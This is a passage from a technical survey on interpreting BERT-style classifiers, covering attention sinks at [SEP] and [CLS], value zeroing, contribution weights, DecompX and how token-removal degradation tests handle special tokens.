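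The same problem affects any layer-based ranking that includes [CLS]. A high score for [CLS] at layer 11 may be correct, but removing the token at the input wouldn't test that.

### Whether [SEP] collects evidence

The importance of [SEP] in the sentiment classifier is harder to explain, because the head doesn't use it. De Cao and colleagues hypothesize that BERT uses [SEP] to aggregate information from the sentence. But DiffMask shows only that replacing the [SEP] state does damage. BERT might instead need that state as a harmless place for attention to go, as *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) proposes.

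*How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence against aggregation, though for a different task. The study used three BERT-style models that judge whether a passage is relevant to a query, and blocked attention between chosen parts of the input from the first layer up to a given one. Blocking all attention among the words of the query and passage, while leaving the routes through [SEP] open, reduced performance on familiar data to the level of random ranking. If [SEP] had been relaying information from those words, performance should have fallen less.

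In the largest model, [SEP] seemed to carry no relevance information. The result for the middle-sized model is less clear, because it still did better than chance with all direct attention from [CLS] to the words blocked. Some information may therefore have reached [CLS] through [SEP]. Vast and colleagues conclude that [SEP] carries little or no relevance information, depending on the model. They also found that [CLS] takes in evidence only in the last few layers, since blocking all attention from [CLS] in earlier layers barely reduced performance.

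In every layer of MiniLM, the smallest model, they stopped [CLS] from receiving anything except its own state. The model should then have been unable to rank passages at all, yet it kept about 80% of its performance, which is a reason for caution about this kind of experiment.

The likely cause is that Vast and colleagues set attention weights to zero after the softmax, so the remaining weights don't increase. [CLS] gives itself less weight when other tokens attract more attention, so this weight alone can reveal something about the text. When the researchers set it by hand for one query and an unrelated passage, MiniLM's relevance estimate rose as the weight increased.

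### Value zeroing

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (Mohebbi and colleagues, 2023) introduced a more selective way to remove a token inside the network. In the attention output at position $i$, $\sum_j\alpha_{ij}v_j$ with attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$, value zeroing sets the value vector $v_j$ to zero in all heads of one layer. It leaves the queries, keys and everything else as they were. The score is the cosine distance between the layer's normal output at position $i$ and its output without $v_j$:

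$$C_{ij}=1-\cos\big(\tilde{x}_i^{\,\neg j},\tilde{x}_i\big)$$

Mohebbi and colleagues argue that removing a token's whole state would be unreliable, because this would also change its query and key, and therefore the distribution of attention. Suppose the attention weights at "film" are 0.5 for "moving", 0.3 for "dull" and 0.2 for "film" itself. Blocking "moving" before the softmax doubles the other two weights to 0.6 and 0.4. Value zeroing leaves them at 0.3 and 0.2 and removes only the contribution from "moving".

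This also means the removal is incomplete. Zeroing a value vector has the same effect on the sum as setting its attention weight to zero after the softmax, as Vast and colleagues did. The key of "moving" still takes half the attention away from the other words, so the leak in MiniLM could also occur here.

| Operation | What it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the token from the text | Its input vector and its position in every layer | Nothing at that position |
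| Mask its input vector | What is specific to that token | A position that can collect evidence in every layer |
| Mask its state after layer $l$ | What the position has collected by then | The earlier layers, and a position that can collect again |
| Block attention to it before the softmax | Its influence on other positions in that layer | Its own state; other tokens get more attention |
| Zero its value vector | Its contribution to other positions in that layer | Its own state and its effect on the attention weights |

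Mohebbi and colleagues tested their scores on sentences in which BERT had to fill in a word that agreed with another, such as "do" or "does". They combined the scores across layers and compared them with how much the probability of the correct form fell when they blanked out each word in the input, one at a time. The rank correlation was 0.26 for the original BERT and 0.31 after fine-tuning, higher than for any other method they tried. For raw attention weights, the correlations were −0.10 and −0.07.

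They take this as evidence that value zeroing is more faithful. But a correlation of 0.31 is low, so removing tokens at the input can rank them quite differently from removing them inside the network. In an example from the fine-tuned model, attention-based scores tended to single out [CLS], although the model made its prediction at the [MASK] position and fine-tuning had not used [CLS].

### Contribution weights and protected tokens

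Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, zeroed value vectors in every layer of large language models and ran a full degradation test that way. Their ranking method measures how far each token's value vector pushes the attention output in the direction it ends up taking. With $\tilde{v}_j$ for the value vector after the layer's output projection, and $o_i$ for the resulting output at position $i$, the contribution weight is

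$$c_{ij}=\frac{\langle o_i,\alpha_{ij}\tilde{v}_j\rangle}{\|o_i\|^2}=\alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\|\tilde{v}_j\|}{\|o_i\|}\cos(o_i,\tilde{v}_j)$$

The contribution weights at one position add up to one, but individual weights can be negative. In a made-up one-dimensional example, an opening token gets 0.8 of the attention and has a value of −0.25, while a word gets 0.2 and has a value of 2. The output is −0.2 + 0.4 = 0.2. The contribution weights are therefore −1 for the opening token and 2 for the word, so the token with the most attention has a negative contribution.

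Real models show a milder version of this. In an eight-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the first token received 71% of the attention on average but had a contribution weight of only 0.14. Researchers call such tokens attention sinks.

For the test, Cunningham and Muça Cirone ranked the tokens by the absolute value of their contribution weights. They zeroed the value vectors of a chosen share of tokens in each layer and let the changes carry through to the layers above. On school mathematics problems, contribution weights did better than raw attention weights and two intermediate methods in all four models, at every share removed. However, the test somewhat favors contribution weights, because they score tokens by the same value vectors that the test removes. All four models were text generators, without a [CLS] token or a classification head.

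Cunningham and Muça Cirone exempted attention sinks from removal in the main test because they wanted to measure the influence of meaningful words. When they lifted the exemption, removing the top tokens by attention weight made the models collapse at once, because attention ranks the sinks first. Removing the top tokens by contribution weight caused a much smoother decline. They treat the collapse as a failure of attention weights. But a ranking scores higher on comprehensiveness when removing its top tokens does more damage, so on a literal reading attention weights now score better than contribution weights, reversing the result of the main test.

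Shrinking the value vector of the first token, a sink, steadily worsened the LLaMA model's predictions, so a ranking that puts this token near the top is partly right about what the model depends on. But in Qwen3-8B, which has several sinks, most of the methods gave some of the sinks low scores. Without protection for the sinks, the model's performance fell early even when the test removed the supposedly least important tokens first.

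## Attention to [SEP] and its effect on the output

In BERT's middle layers, [SEP] receives more attention than all the other tokens combined, which makes it an attention sink like the first token of a LLaMA model. Small changes in this attention hardly affect BERT's predictions, even though the heavy attention seems to fit the DiffMask finding that a sentiment classifier needs the hidden state at [SEP].

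### Half the attention, little effect

For *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues ran BERT-base on 1,000 Wikipedia passages and recorded the weights of all 144 attention heads, twelve in each of the twelve layers. Each passage had up to 128 tokens and consisted of two paragraphs, each followed by a [SEP]. In layers 6 to 10, the two [SEP] tokens received over half of the attention, compared with the roughly 1/64 they would receive if it were spread evenly. Heads in the early layers attended heavily to [CLS], and those in the deepest layers to full stops and commas.

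"What Does BERT Look At?" measures how much attention to [SEP] matters by computing the gradient of BERT's loss on its pre-training task, predicting masked words, with respect to each attention weight. Starting in layer 5, attention to [SEP] becomes high and its gradients become very small, so attending slightly more or less to [SEP] would hardly change the predictions. This result is for pre-trained BERT, and a classifier trained on sentiment could behave differently.

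Clark and colleagues suggest that attention to [SEP] is a "no-op", an operation that does nothing. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so a head cannot attend to nothing. For example, the tenth head of layer 8 links direct objects to their verbs, and attends to the correct verb for 86.8% of them. Words that aren't nouns can't be direct objects, and for these the head attends mostly to [SEP]. The head seems to attend to [SEP] when the text has nothing that fits its pattern.

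They also considered whether [SEP] collects information about its segment for other heads to use, which is how De Cao and colleagues later explained the DiffMask result. They doubted it because heads at a [SEP] position give more than 90% of their attention to the two [SEP] tokens. But this argument assumes that the words contribute little because their attention weights are small.

### Weight times vector length

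That assumption is wrong, as Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) showed in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*. They rewrite the output of one attention head at position $i$ as

$$y_i=\sum_j\alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j),\qquad f(x)=(xW^V+b^V)W^O$$

Here $x_j$ is the hidden state that enters the layer at position $j$, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight. The function $f$ computes the value vector and projects it back to the dimension of the hidden state. The size of a token's contribution is the length of the weighted vector, $\|\alpha_{ij}f(x_j)\|$, so a large weight adds little when $f(x_j)$ is very short.

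Suppose a head at "film" gives 0.9 of its attention to [SEP] and 0.1 to "moving". If their transformed vectors have lengths of 0.1 and 3, respectively, their contributions are 0.09 and 0.30, so "moving" contributes more than three times as much as [SEP] with a ninth of the attention.

Kobayashi and colleagues measured both factors in pre-trained BERT on 992 of the Wikipedia passages from the earlier study. The table shows the rank correlation between a token's attention weight and the length of its transformed vector.

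| Token | Correlation of weight and length |
|---|---|
| [SEP] | −0.69 |
| [CLS] | −0.34 |
| Commas and full stops | −0.25 |
| All others | −0.06 |

The more attention [SEP] receives, the shorter its vector tends to be. The product of attention weight and vector length was generally small for [SEP], [CLS] and punctuation, despite their large weights. The researchers see this as support for the no-op reading. Rarer words also tended to have longer vectors (correlation 0.75), while attention weights were almost unrelated to word frequency (0.06).

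The short vectors also account for the small gradients. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to the head's output at position $i$, the gradient with respect to a single weight is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\alpha_{ij}}=g_i\cdot f(x_j)$$

At a given position, $g_i$ is the same for every token the head attends to, so a token with a short vector usually has a small gradient. The two studies largely measure the same property of [SEP], so they are not independent evidence for the no-op reading.

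A [SEP] position that attends almost entirely to [SEP] tokens could still take in more from the words, which also weakens the case against [SEP] as a collector of information. Suppose a head at [SEP] gives 0.92 of its attention to the [SEP] tokens, whose vectors have length 0.1, and 0.08 to a word whose vector has length 1.5. After weighting by attention, the word contributes 0.12 and the [SEP] tokens at most 0.092.

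### What [CLS] takes from around [SEP]

Brunner and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the weights by a different method. In the smaller BERT, each head's value vectors have 64 numbers. With more than 64 tokens, some of these vectors must be combinations of others, so different sets of weights can produce exactly the same output. They subtracted the part of the weights that has no effect on the output and called the rest "effective attention". On the same Wikipedia data, effective attention did not have the peak at [SEP] that the original weights had in the middle layers.

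Effective attention is identical to raw attention for texts of fewer than 64 tokens, which include most single sentences from film reviews. For these sentences, multiplying each attention weight by the norm of the corresponding vector is more useful.

Brunner and colleagues also applied their gradient measure of mixing to the [CLS] state of pre-trained BERT, using 408 sentence pairs. Most of the context came from around the first [SEP], which separates the two sentences. The tokens directly before and after that [SEP] contributed the most, and the second sentence seemed to contribute more than the first.

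They attribute this to next-sentence prediction, a pre-training task in which BERT uses [CLS] to judge whether the second text follows the first. For that task, [SEP] could be useful for marking the boundary between the texts, even if the evidence comes from neighbouring tokens. The result doesn't carry over directly to sentiment classification, where the input usually has one segment and so no such boundary. The measure is also approximate, because gradients with respect to the input ignore the size of the input vectors, which Kobayashi and colleagues criticise.

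Clark and colleagues found that [CLS] attends very broadly in the last layer, with an attention entropy of 3.89 nats, equivalent to an even spread over about 49 tokens. This is compatible with Brunner and colleagues' finding, since by that layer the states at many positions may contain information from around the border.

### Small gradients and indispensable states

A small gradient for attention to [SEP] is compatible with the DiffMask result because the two experiments change different things. The gradient measures the effect of slightly changing one attention weight while all the others stay fixed. DiffMask replaces the whole state at [SEP], including the properties that attract attention to it and keep its value vector short. If heads rely on that state to contribute little to the output, replacing it could shift their attention back to the words and add information that they normally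 leave out.

The "film" example shows how different the effects can be. We can treat the vectors as single numbers, 0.1 for [SEP] and 3 for "moving", and suppose a replacement state at [SEP] has a value of 1 and attracts only half the attention.

| Change | Weight on [SEP] | Value at [SEP] | Output at "film" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.390 |
| Raise only the weight on [SEP] | 0.91 | 0.1 | 0.391 |
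| Set the value at [SEP] to zero | 0.90 | 0 | 0.300 |
| Replace the state at [SEP] | 0.50 | 1 | 2.000 |
| Block attention to [SEP] before the softmax | 0 | none | 3.000 |

The second row corresponds to the gradient. In a running model, the extra 0.01 of attention would have to come from "moving", and the output would fall by 0.029. Attending to [SEP] affects the output mostly by reducing the attention on other tokens, and a gradient for the [SEP] weight alone leaves this out.

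This explanation is an inference that De Cao and colleagues did not test. There is some evidence that the [SEP] state attracts attention in this way. *Understanding and Overcoming the Challenges of Efficient Transformer Quantization* (2021) found that most tokens attended to [SEP] in a head in BERT's eleventh layer. The paper suggests that a few extremely large numbers in the hidden states lead to this pattern.

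In *Quantizable Transformers*, Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023) studied these outliers in a BERT classifier trained on MNLI. In layers 10 and 11, more than 97% of the outliers were at [SEP], full stops and commas. A head associated with the outliers often gave these tokens almost all its attention, and their value vectors were small, so its output was small. In other cases, the head gave some attention to other tokens and updated the representations of only some tokens in the text.

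They then pre-trained BERT with a modified softmax that can produce weights of exactly zero:

$$\mathrm{clip}\big((\zeta-\gamma)\,\mathrm{softmax}(x)+\gamma,\;0,\;1\big)$$

With $\zeta=1$ and $\gamma=-0.03$, any ordinary attention weight below about 0.029 becomes zero. A head can then output nothing by spreading its attention evenly over 35 or more tokens, without a sink. BERT's largest activation fell from 735 to 20, and its perplexity improved slightly, from 4.49 to 4.41. The extreme activations are evidently unnecessary when heads can output nothing another way.

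Bondarenko and colleagues come closest to testing this inference, but they measured outliers and performance, not the effect of masking [SEP]. Running DiffMask on a classifier built from the modified BERT would test the inference directly. If [SEP] states matter only because they let heads stay idle, they should be much easier to mask in that classifier.

Further support comes from BERT-based models that judge whether a passage is relevant to a query. In the two larger models, Vast and colleagues found that an attribution method marked some of the attention from [SEP] positions to the words as important. But the feed-forward processing at [SEP] was unimportant, which would be odd if [SEP] were collecting useful information. They conclude that [SEP] more likely works as a sink that lowers attention elsewhere.

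DiffMask's learned replacement vector counts against the idle-head explanation, because DiffMask could have learned a vector that attracts attention and adds little, as [SEP] does. That may not have been possible, since the same vector replaces every masked state in a layer and would have turned many words into attention sinks as well. But the [SEP] state may also contain text-specific information that a shared vector can't supply. Both explanations remain possible for the sentiment classifier.

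### Sinks that do carry something

Recent work on attention sinks covers far more text generators than classifiers, but Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2025) include encoders in *What are you sinking?*. They count a token as a sink if at least 30 to 50% of positions give it a weight above a threshold, typically the 90th percentile. In BERT and the multilingual XLM-RoBERTa, the sink shifts from the opening token in early layers to the closing token in deeper ones, much as Clark and colleagues saw with [CLS] and [SEP].

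Ruscio and colleagues interpret sinks as reference points that help the model relate tokens to each other. A survey, *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), instead explains BERT's sinks by the no-op theory. The percentile criterion can't distinguish between these views because it uses only attention weights, so it treats a sink with a short vector and one with a long vector alike.

Some sinks do have large value vectors. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) distinguishes sinks that leave other tokens almost unchanged from "broadcast" sinks, which have value vectors as large as those of ordinary tokens and send a shared update to many positions. Both kinds occurred in image transformers with extra tokens added as workspace. A large value vector may still carry little information about the text. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) reports that a sink's value vector varies much less than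 those of other tokens, and a vector that is nearly constant across texts can't be used to tell them apart.

*Attention Sinks* (2025) describes how [SEP] could be essential without collecting information from any words. In the first layer of a constructed network with two attention layers, every token after [SEP] attends to it and receives a tag. The second layer uses these tags to average over the right tokens. Replacing the [SEP] state would remove the tags and ruin the result. The construction proves that this mechanism is possible, but not that BERT uses it.

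*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) found that for each component that contributes to GPT-2's attention sink, some other model lacks that component but still has a sink. Sinks must therefore arise in several ways, so results from one kind of model may not apply to another.

In BERT-based models, [CLS] may also change roles with depth. Vast and colleagues applied each model's classification head to the [CLS] state after every layer. The probabilities barely distinguished relevant passages from irrelevant ones until about layer 7 of 12 in the smallest model and layer 18 of 24 in the largest. Vast and colleagues suggest that [CLS] serves as a no-op token before those layers. But in the middle-sized model, the [CLS] state came close to the final prediction soon after layer 3.

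### Ranking tokens by raw attention

A simple attention ranking scores each token by the average attention it receives. In BERT, this would rank [SEP] first in layers 6 to 10, and often rank [CLS] highly in earlier layers and punctuation highly in later ones. In a degradation test that can remove special tokens, the ranking's test score would then depend heavily on how removing [SEP] affects the classifier's output.

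In the earlier example of "a dull but moving film", the word order *film, a, moving, but, dull* had an AOPC of 0.318. Suppose that raw attention gives the same order with [SEP] in front. If deleting [SEP] has no effect, the first of the six steps contributes a drop of zero and the AOPC falls to 0.265. If the deletion disrupts the model and the probability drops to 0.50 and stays there, the AOPC rises to 0.40. The score is higher in the second case, although the ranking is no better at finding the words behind the prediction.

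Either outcome is plausible for BERT. DiffMask's input results don't settle the question, because a sink could form again at the masked position. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) found that in text generators trained with a fixed opening token, removing that token at inference also removed the sink. BERT always sees [SEP] in training, so deleting it could have a similar effect.

Protecting the special tokens from removal would only partly solve the problem, because raw attention may still rank punctuation above the words that matter. The MNLI classifier had outliers at full stops and commas as well as at [SEP]. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found sinks in these models that move during generation and often fall on punctuation.

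Raw attention can also mislead when the tokens are not sinks. For each head in Laya, the encoder that scores each option at a marker token, Khan and colleagues measured the attention from the markers to the option names and how much disabling the head changed the model's preference for those names. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.01 across 448 heads. It was 0.73 across groups of four neighbouring layers, though that figure is based on only 13 overlapping groups.

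In the last layer, 32.6% of the markers' attention also went to the text that Laya was classifying. Blocking all attention from the markers to that text in all 28 layers left accuracy unchanged at 90.3%. Laya still depends on the text, but information from it can affect the decision through other parts of the model, such as the two additional layers that mix all the token states before scoring.

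## DecompX and tests that never remove the special tokens

A degradation test can keep [CLS] and [SEP] from distorting its results by never removing them. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023) used this rule to test DecompX, a method that splits a classifier's output into a contribution from every input token. DecompX scored far higher than the competing methods. But because the test never removed [CLS] and [SEP], it couldn't evaluate their attribution scores, and one version of DecompX gives [SEP] a score that Modarressi and colleagues consider too high.

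### Splitting a prediction among the input tokens

DecompX writes the hidden state at position $i$ as a sum of parts, one for every input token $k$:

$$h_i^{(l)}=\sum_k h_{i\leftarrow k}^{(l)}$$

Before the first layer, DecompX attributes the vector at "film" entirely to "film". As attention mixes the positions, DecompX keeps each token's contribution separate and carries it through the same operations as the whole state.

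Attention is easy to decompose because, once a layer has computed its attention weights, its output is a weighted sum of transformed states. The same weights and transformations can therefore be applied to each part of a state separately. Suppose a head at "film" gives "moving" half its attention weight, and the state at "moving" contains a part from "dull". After the transformation, half of that part counts towards "dull" at the position of "film".

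Layers also add biases, which are fixed vectors that come from no token. DecompX divides each bias among the tokens in proportion to the absolute dot product of the bias with each token's part. For normalisation, it centres each part and divides the result by the standard deviation of the whole vector.

The feed-forward network is harder because it applies a curved function $f$ to each number. DecompX replaces the curve with a straight line through the origin and the point that the classifier actually reached. If the number $u$ is the sum of parts $u_k$, token $k$ receives

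$$\frac{f(u)}{u}\,u_k$$

and these shares add up to exactly $f(u)$.

DecompX treats the classification head in the same way, starting from the parts of the final [CLS] state. The result is a signed attribution score for each token and class, and the scores add up to the class score before the softmax:

$$y_c=\sum_k y_{c\leftarrow k}$$

The scores can add up correctly and still be unfaithful. BERT's head usually includes a layer that applies tanh. Suppose "moving" contributes 3 to one number there and "dull" contributes −1. Their sum is 2, and tanh turns it into 0.964. DecompX replaces tanh with a straight line, which gives "moving" 1.446 and "dull" −0.482. But removing the −1 from "dull" raises the output by only 0.031, to tanh(3), or 0.995. The line is exact at the original input but can be badly wrong once a contribution is removed.

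DecompX also treats the attention weights as fixed. It credits a token for the vector it contributes, but not for changing how much attention other tokens receive. This matters for [SEP], whose main effect may be to draw attention away from the words.

### Results on four datasets

Modarressi and colleagues tested DecompX on BERT classifiers for SST-2, MNLI, QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question) and HateXplain (hate speech). They replaced the top-ranked tokens with [MASK], which BERT knows from pre-training, to make the damaged texts less unfamiliar. (*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) argues that masked texts remain out-of-distribution unless fine-tuning includes them too.)

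Two of the competing methods, GlobEnc and ALTI, also analyse how each layer mixes tokens. They reduce the mixing to one number per pair of positions and combine the layers by multiplying these numbers, a procedure called rollout. DecompX avoids rollout because rollout discards the direction of each contribution. The table shows AOPC averaged over the shares of tokens masked.

| Method | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
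|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |
| GlobEnc with feed-forward networks | 0.326 | 0.533 | 0.354 | 0.406 |
| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| Gradient times input | 0.310 | 0.544 | 0.366 | 0.433 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |

DecompX leads on every dataset, and its lead over ALTI on SST-2 is 0.211. The comparison includes no random order, but Modarressi and colleagues also masked the least important tokens first, which is a better safeguard than one. With DecompX's ranking, the average fall in probability on SST-2 was then −0.001, which is almost no change. ALTI came next with 0.040.

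Some of this lead probably comes from the signs of the scores. GlobEnc and ALTI measure only the size of a contribution, and Modarressi and colleagues scored the gradient methods by vector length, which is never negative. For a positive prediction on "a dull but moving film", such a method may rank "dull" near the top, even though masking it would raise the probability of that prediction. Arras and colleagues had found the same problem with squared gradients.

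The accuracy figures support this explanation. Accuracy on SST-2, averaged over all masking levels, was 40.8% when DecompX chose the tokens, which is worse than guessing between two classes, and at least 57% with each of the other methods. Masking the supporting words first apparently left many texts with mostly opposing evidence, and the classifier switched to the other class.

Keeping only the 10% of tokens ranked highest by DecompX lowered accuracy on SST-2 by 2.64 points, from 92.89%. The drop was 7.34 points for the best competing method that analyses the mixing of tokens and 15.6 points for the best gradient method. For a 20-word sentence, 10% is two words, plus the protected special tokens.

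This is an impressive result for finding a small sufficient set, but DecompX chooses the words after the classifier has made its prediction. It favours words that support the predicted class, so a mixed review can become one-sided. High accuracy on the remaining words may therefore reflect hindsight bias, and it doesn't show that the classifier didn't use the removed words.

### What happens without the classification head

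Modarressi and colleagues left components out of DecompX one at a time to find out which ones matter. This changed only the scores, while the classifier under test stayed complete.

| Version of DecompX | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |
| Without biases | 0.635 | 0.705 | 0.437 | 0.615 |
| Without feed-forward networks | 0.494 | 0.601 | 0.452 | 0.546 |
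| Without the classification head | 0.288 | 0.591 | 0.380 | 0.435 |

Leaving out the classification head hurt the results most on all four datasets. On SST-2, AOPC fell by more than half, to below that of every competing method. Without the head, a token's score is the length of its part of the final [CLS] state. A long part may point in a direction that the head ignores, or support the other class.

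Modarressi and colleagues conclude that an explanation can't be complete without the classification head. Their evidence doesn't isolate the head's effect, because replacing the head's output with a vector length also removes the scores' signs. Ranking tokens by the absolute values of the full DecompX scores would separate the two effects, but the paper doesn't report this comparison.

In the ablation, the full and headless versions of DecompX start from the same parts of the same final [CLS] state, but their AOPC scores on SST-2 are 0.627 and 0.288. When layers are ranked, a poor curve for the last layer can therefore come from how a method turns hidden states into scores, even if those states contain enough information to rank the tokens well.

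### The score of [SEP]

Leaving out the biases slightly raised AOPC on three of the four datasets, so someone choosing by this test alone would probably drop them. Modarressi and colleagues keep them partly because the scores otherwise don't add up to the classifier's output, and partly because "presumably less influential special tokens such as [SEP]" receive disproportionate weight without them. In their example, a sentence pair from MNLI, both versions rank the tokens in the same order, but only the full version makes clear which tokens count for the prediction and which count against it.

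According to a footnote, the importance of special tokens doesn't affect the results because the test can't remove them. This is correct, and it makes the comparison of word rankings cleaner. But it also means the test can't show whether adding the biases corrects the score of [SEP] or merely lowers it.

Much of the argument therefore depends on the assumption marked by "presumably." The DiffMask results support a low score for [SEP] on SST-2, but a high score could be right on a two-segment task like MNLI.

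### Two explanations with identical curves

Protection allows two explanations to disagree almost completely and still get the same result. Suppose methods P and Q give these attribution scores for the positive prediction on "a dull but moving film":

| Token | Method P | Method Q |
|---|---|---|
| [SEP] | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| moving | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| dull | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| film | 0.02 | 0.12 |

The small remainder goes to [CLS], "a" and "but", which both methods rank below "film". The prediction depends mostly on a separator that appears in every text according to P, but mostly on "moving" according to Q.

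If the test protects [SEP], both methods remove "moving", then "dull", then "film". In the earlier invented example, removing "moving" lowered the probability from 0.90 to 0.40. If also removing "dull" raises it to 0.48, and then removing "film" raises it to 0.49, the three drops from 0.90 are 0.50, 0.42 and 0.41, and both methods have an AOPC of 0.443. Their scores would remain equal with more steps if they also remove "a" and "but" in the same order.

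In general, let $R$ be the set of removable tokens, and let $s$ and $s'$ be two sets of attribution scores without ties. The curves are identical whenever

$$s_i>s_j\iff s'_i>s'_j\qquad\text{for all } i,j\in R$$

This condition depends only on the order of the unprotected tokens' scores, not their sizes. The protected tokens could have any scores without changing the result, so an AOPC of 0.443 beside P's heatmap is no evidence for the dark patch over [SEP].

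If the test could remove [SEP], P would remove it first and Q would not reach it within three steps. If removing it had no effect, P's AOPC would fall to 0.307. If removing it instead lowered the probability to 0.30 and later removals left it there, P's AOPC would rise to 0.60 and exceed Q's. The result would then at least reflect the disagreement, but its meaning would depend on how the test removed the token.

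### Protecting, masking or deleting

| Rule | What the classifier receives | What a fall in probability can show |
|---|---|---|
| Protect special tokens | The usual markers and a damaged text | The effect of damaging the words, but nothing about the markers |
| Replace them with [MASK] | The same number of positions, with unfamiliar tokens at some of them | That the classifier needed the original markers as inputs, or that the replacement disturbed it |
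| Delete them | A shorter input, with the remaining tokens in new positions | The loss of a marker, its position or both |

Masking [CLS] or [SEP] tests only the token's starting vector, as DiffMask's input masks do. A flat degradation curve therefore wouldn't mean that the later states at that position were unimportant.

Deleting [CLS] can change which hidden state the classifier uses. In the PaddleNLP library, BERT's head takes the state at the first position without checking which token is there. AllenNLP's *cls pooler* also takes the first vector, which is typically [CLS]. If the test deleted [CLS] from the example, the head would use the final state at "a". If the test then deleted "a", the head would use the state at "dull".

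The probability can therefore fall because the head receives a state from a position it wasn't trained to use, even if [CLS] had contributed nothing as an input. Deleting an unimportant article such as "the" later in the test can also have a large effect, because the head then reads from yet another token.

Removing [CLS] may have only a small effect in some classifiers, since Goyal and colleagues found that the classification head can work almost as well with the final state from another position. However, they kept [CLS] in the input. Even a small drop after removing it would combine the effect of losing [CLS] with the effect of reading from a different position, so it couldn't support an attribution score for either.

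Never removing the special tokens is the most sensible of the three rules for comparing word rankings. When one curve combines the removal of words and special tokens, the cause of a drop is hard to identify. A separate experiment could test the special tokens with an operation suited to the question, such as masking only the starting vector or only the state after one layer.

The rule also affects what a percentage means. "A dull but moving film" has seven tokens including the two special tokens, so half is 3.5. If the percentage covers only the five words, half is 2.5. Two tests that both report masking 50% of a short review may therefore remove different numbers of words. Modarressi and colleagues don't specify whether their percentages include the protected tokens.

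### Which rule recent papers use

Few recent papers are as explicit as *DecompX* about never removing the special tokens, and even *DecompX* gives the rule in a footnote to a discussion of biases. *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains* (2025) both states its rule and explains it. In tests on 5,000 photographs, it blocks attention to the highest-ranked tokens of image transformers and tracks accuracy. It exempts [CLS] and the registers, which are extra tokens that some image models use as workspace, because masking them lowers performance so much that the comparisons become less useful.

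That is a good reason for an exemption when the aim is to compare rankings of image patches. But the drop is also evidence that the models depend on those tokens, as with the attention sinks that Cunningham and Muça Cirone exempted. In the protected test, a ranking scores no better for putting those tokens at the top.

*Contrast-CAT* describes removing the top 10% to 90% of input tokens from BERT and other classifiers, but gives no rule for special tokens in this test. It mentions that TIS, a competing method, keeps special tokens such as [CLS] when it masks groups of tokens to calculate its scores, but this doesn't show that the removal test also kept them.

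The missing rule about special tokens affects how *Contrast-CAT* computes its attributions as well as how it is evaluated. The method computes up to 30 candidate sets of attribution scores for a text, runs a deletion test on each, and averages those that do best. This selection raised the average AOPC over four datasets from 0.556 to 0.696. If the deletion test can remove [CLS], it may favour candidates that rank [CLS] highly, because removing [CLS] disrupts the classification head. The method would then be fitted to the quirks of the deletion test and evaluated with the same kind of test.

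*PR-XAI* (Azarkhalili, Li and Libbrecht, ACL 2026) also states no rule for special tokens. It treats the tokens at each layer as nodes in a graph, links them according to attention weights and gradients, and ranks them with PageRank. Its test replaces 10% to 90% of the tokens with [MASK]. *Generalized Attention Flow* (2025), an earlier method by two of the same researchers, uses the same masking levels and also states no rule for special tokens.

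The omission matters because *PR-XAI* scores the special tokens. Its heatmap for "although this dog is not cute, it is very smart." gives [CLS] and [SEP] most of the weight in BERT's first three layers, while "not", "cute" and "smart" stand out in the last four. The sentence has about 14 tokens, including punctuation and the two special tokens, so the 10% step masks only one or two. If the test allowed the removal of [CLS] and [SEP], they could take up that whole step in a ranking based on an early layer. If it protected them, the step would mask words instead, and the same scores would produce a different curve.

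Azarkhalili and colleagues also reran DecompX on an SST-2 classifier and got an AOPC of 0.396, far below the original 0.627. Integrated gradients rose from 0.340 to 0.401, so DecompX went from far ahead to slightly behind. The researchers attribute DecompX's limited precision partly to a reliance on rollout, although avoiding rollout was one of its main innovations. Differences in the trained classifiers, test sentences, settings or treatment of the signs could explain the new scores. A different rule for [CLS] and [SEP] could also explain them, since *PR-XAI* doesn't state which tokens its test could mask.

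## How the way of removing tokens changes the curve

How a test removes ordinary words also affects its degradation curve, because the probability can fall due to lost evidence or the model's difficulty with damaged text.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large the second effect can be. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in a set of photographs with an average colour, an image classifier's accuracy dropped from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new classifier trained on photographs altered the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels contained enough information to classify most of the photographs, but the original classifier had not been trained to use so few.

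### Removing features and retraining

ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", scores the pixels in every training and test image with an explanation method, replaces the top-scoring share, trains a new network from scratch on the damaged images and measures its accuracy. Removing the pixels that a good explanation method ranks highest should lower accuracy more than removing random pixels. In tests on three photograph datasets, three basic methods, including plain gradients and integrated gradients, did no better than random removal. Only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which both combine many noisy estimates, clearly beat it.

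They also tried ROAR on artificial data for which the informative features are known. Each example has 16 features:

$$\mathbf{x}=\frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10}+\mathbf{d}\eta+\frac{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}{10}$$

The label is 1 when $z$ is positive. Only the first four entries of $\mathbf{a}$ are nonzero, so four features contain the signal $z$, while the noise $\eta$ affects all 16. The worst possible ranking puts the 12 uninformative features first. Under this ranking, accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were a good one, but with retraining it stayed level until all 12 were removed.

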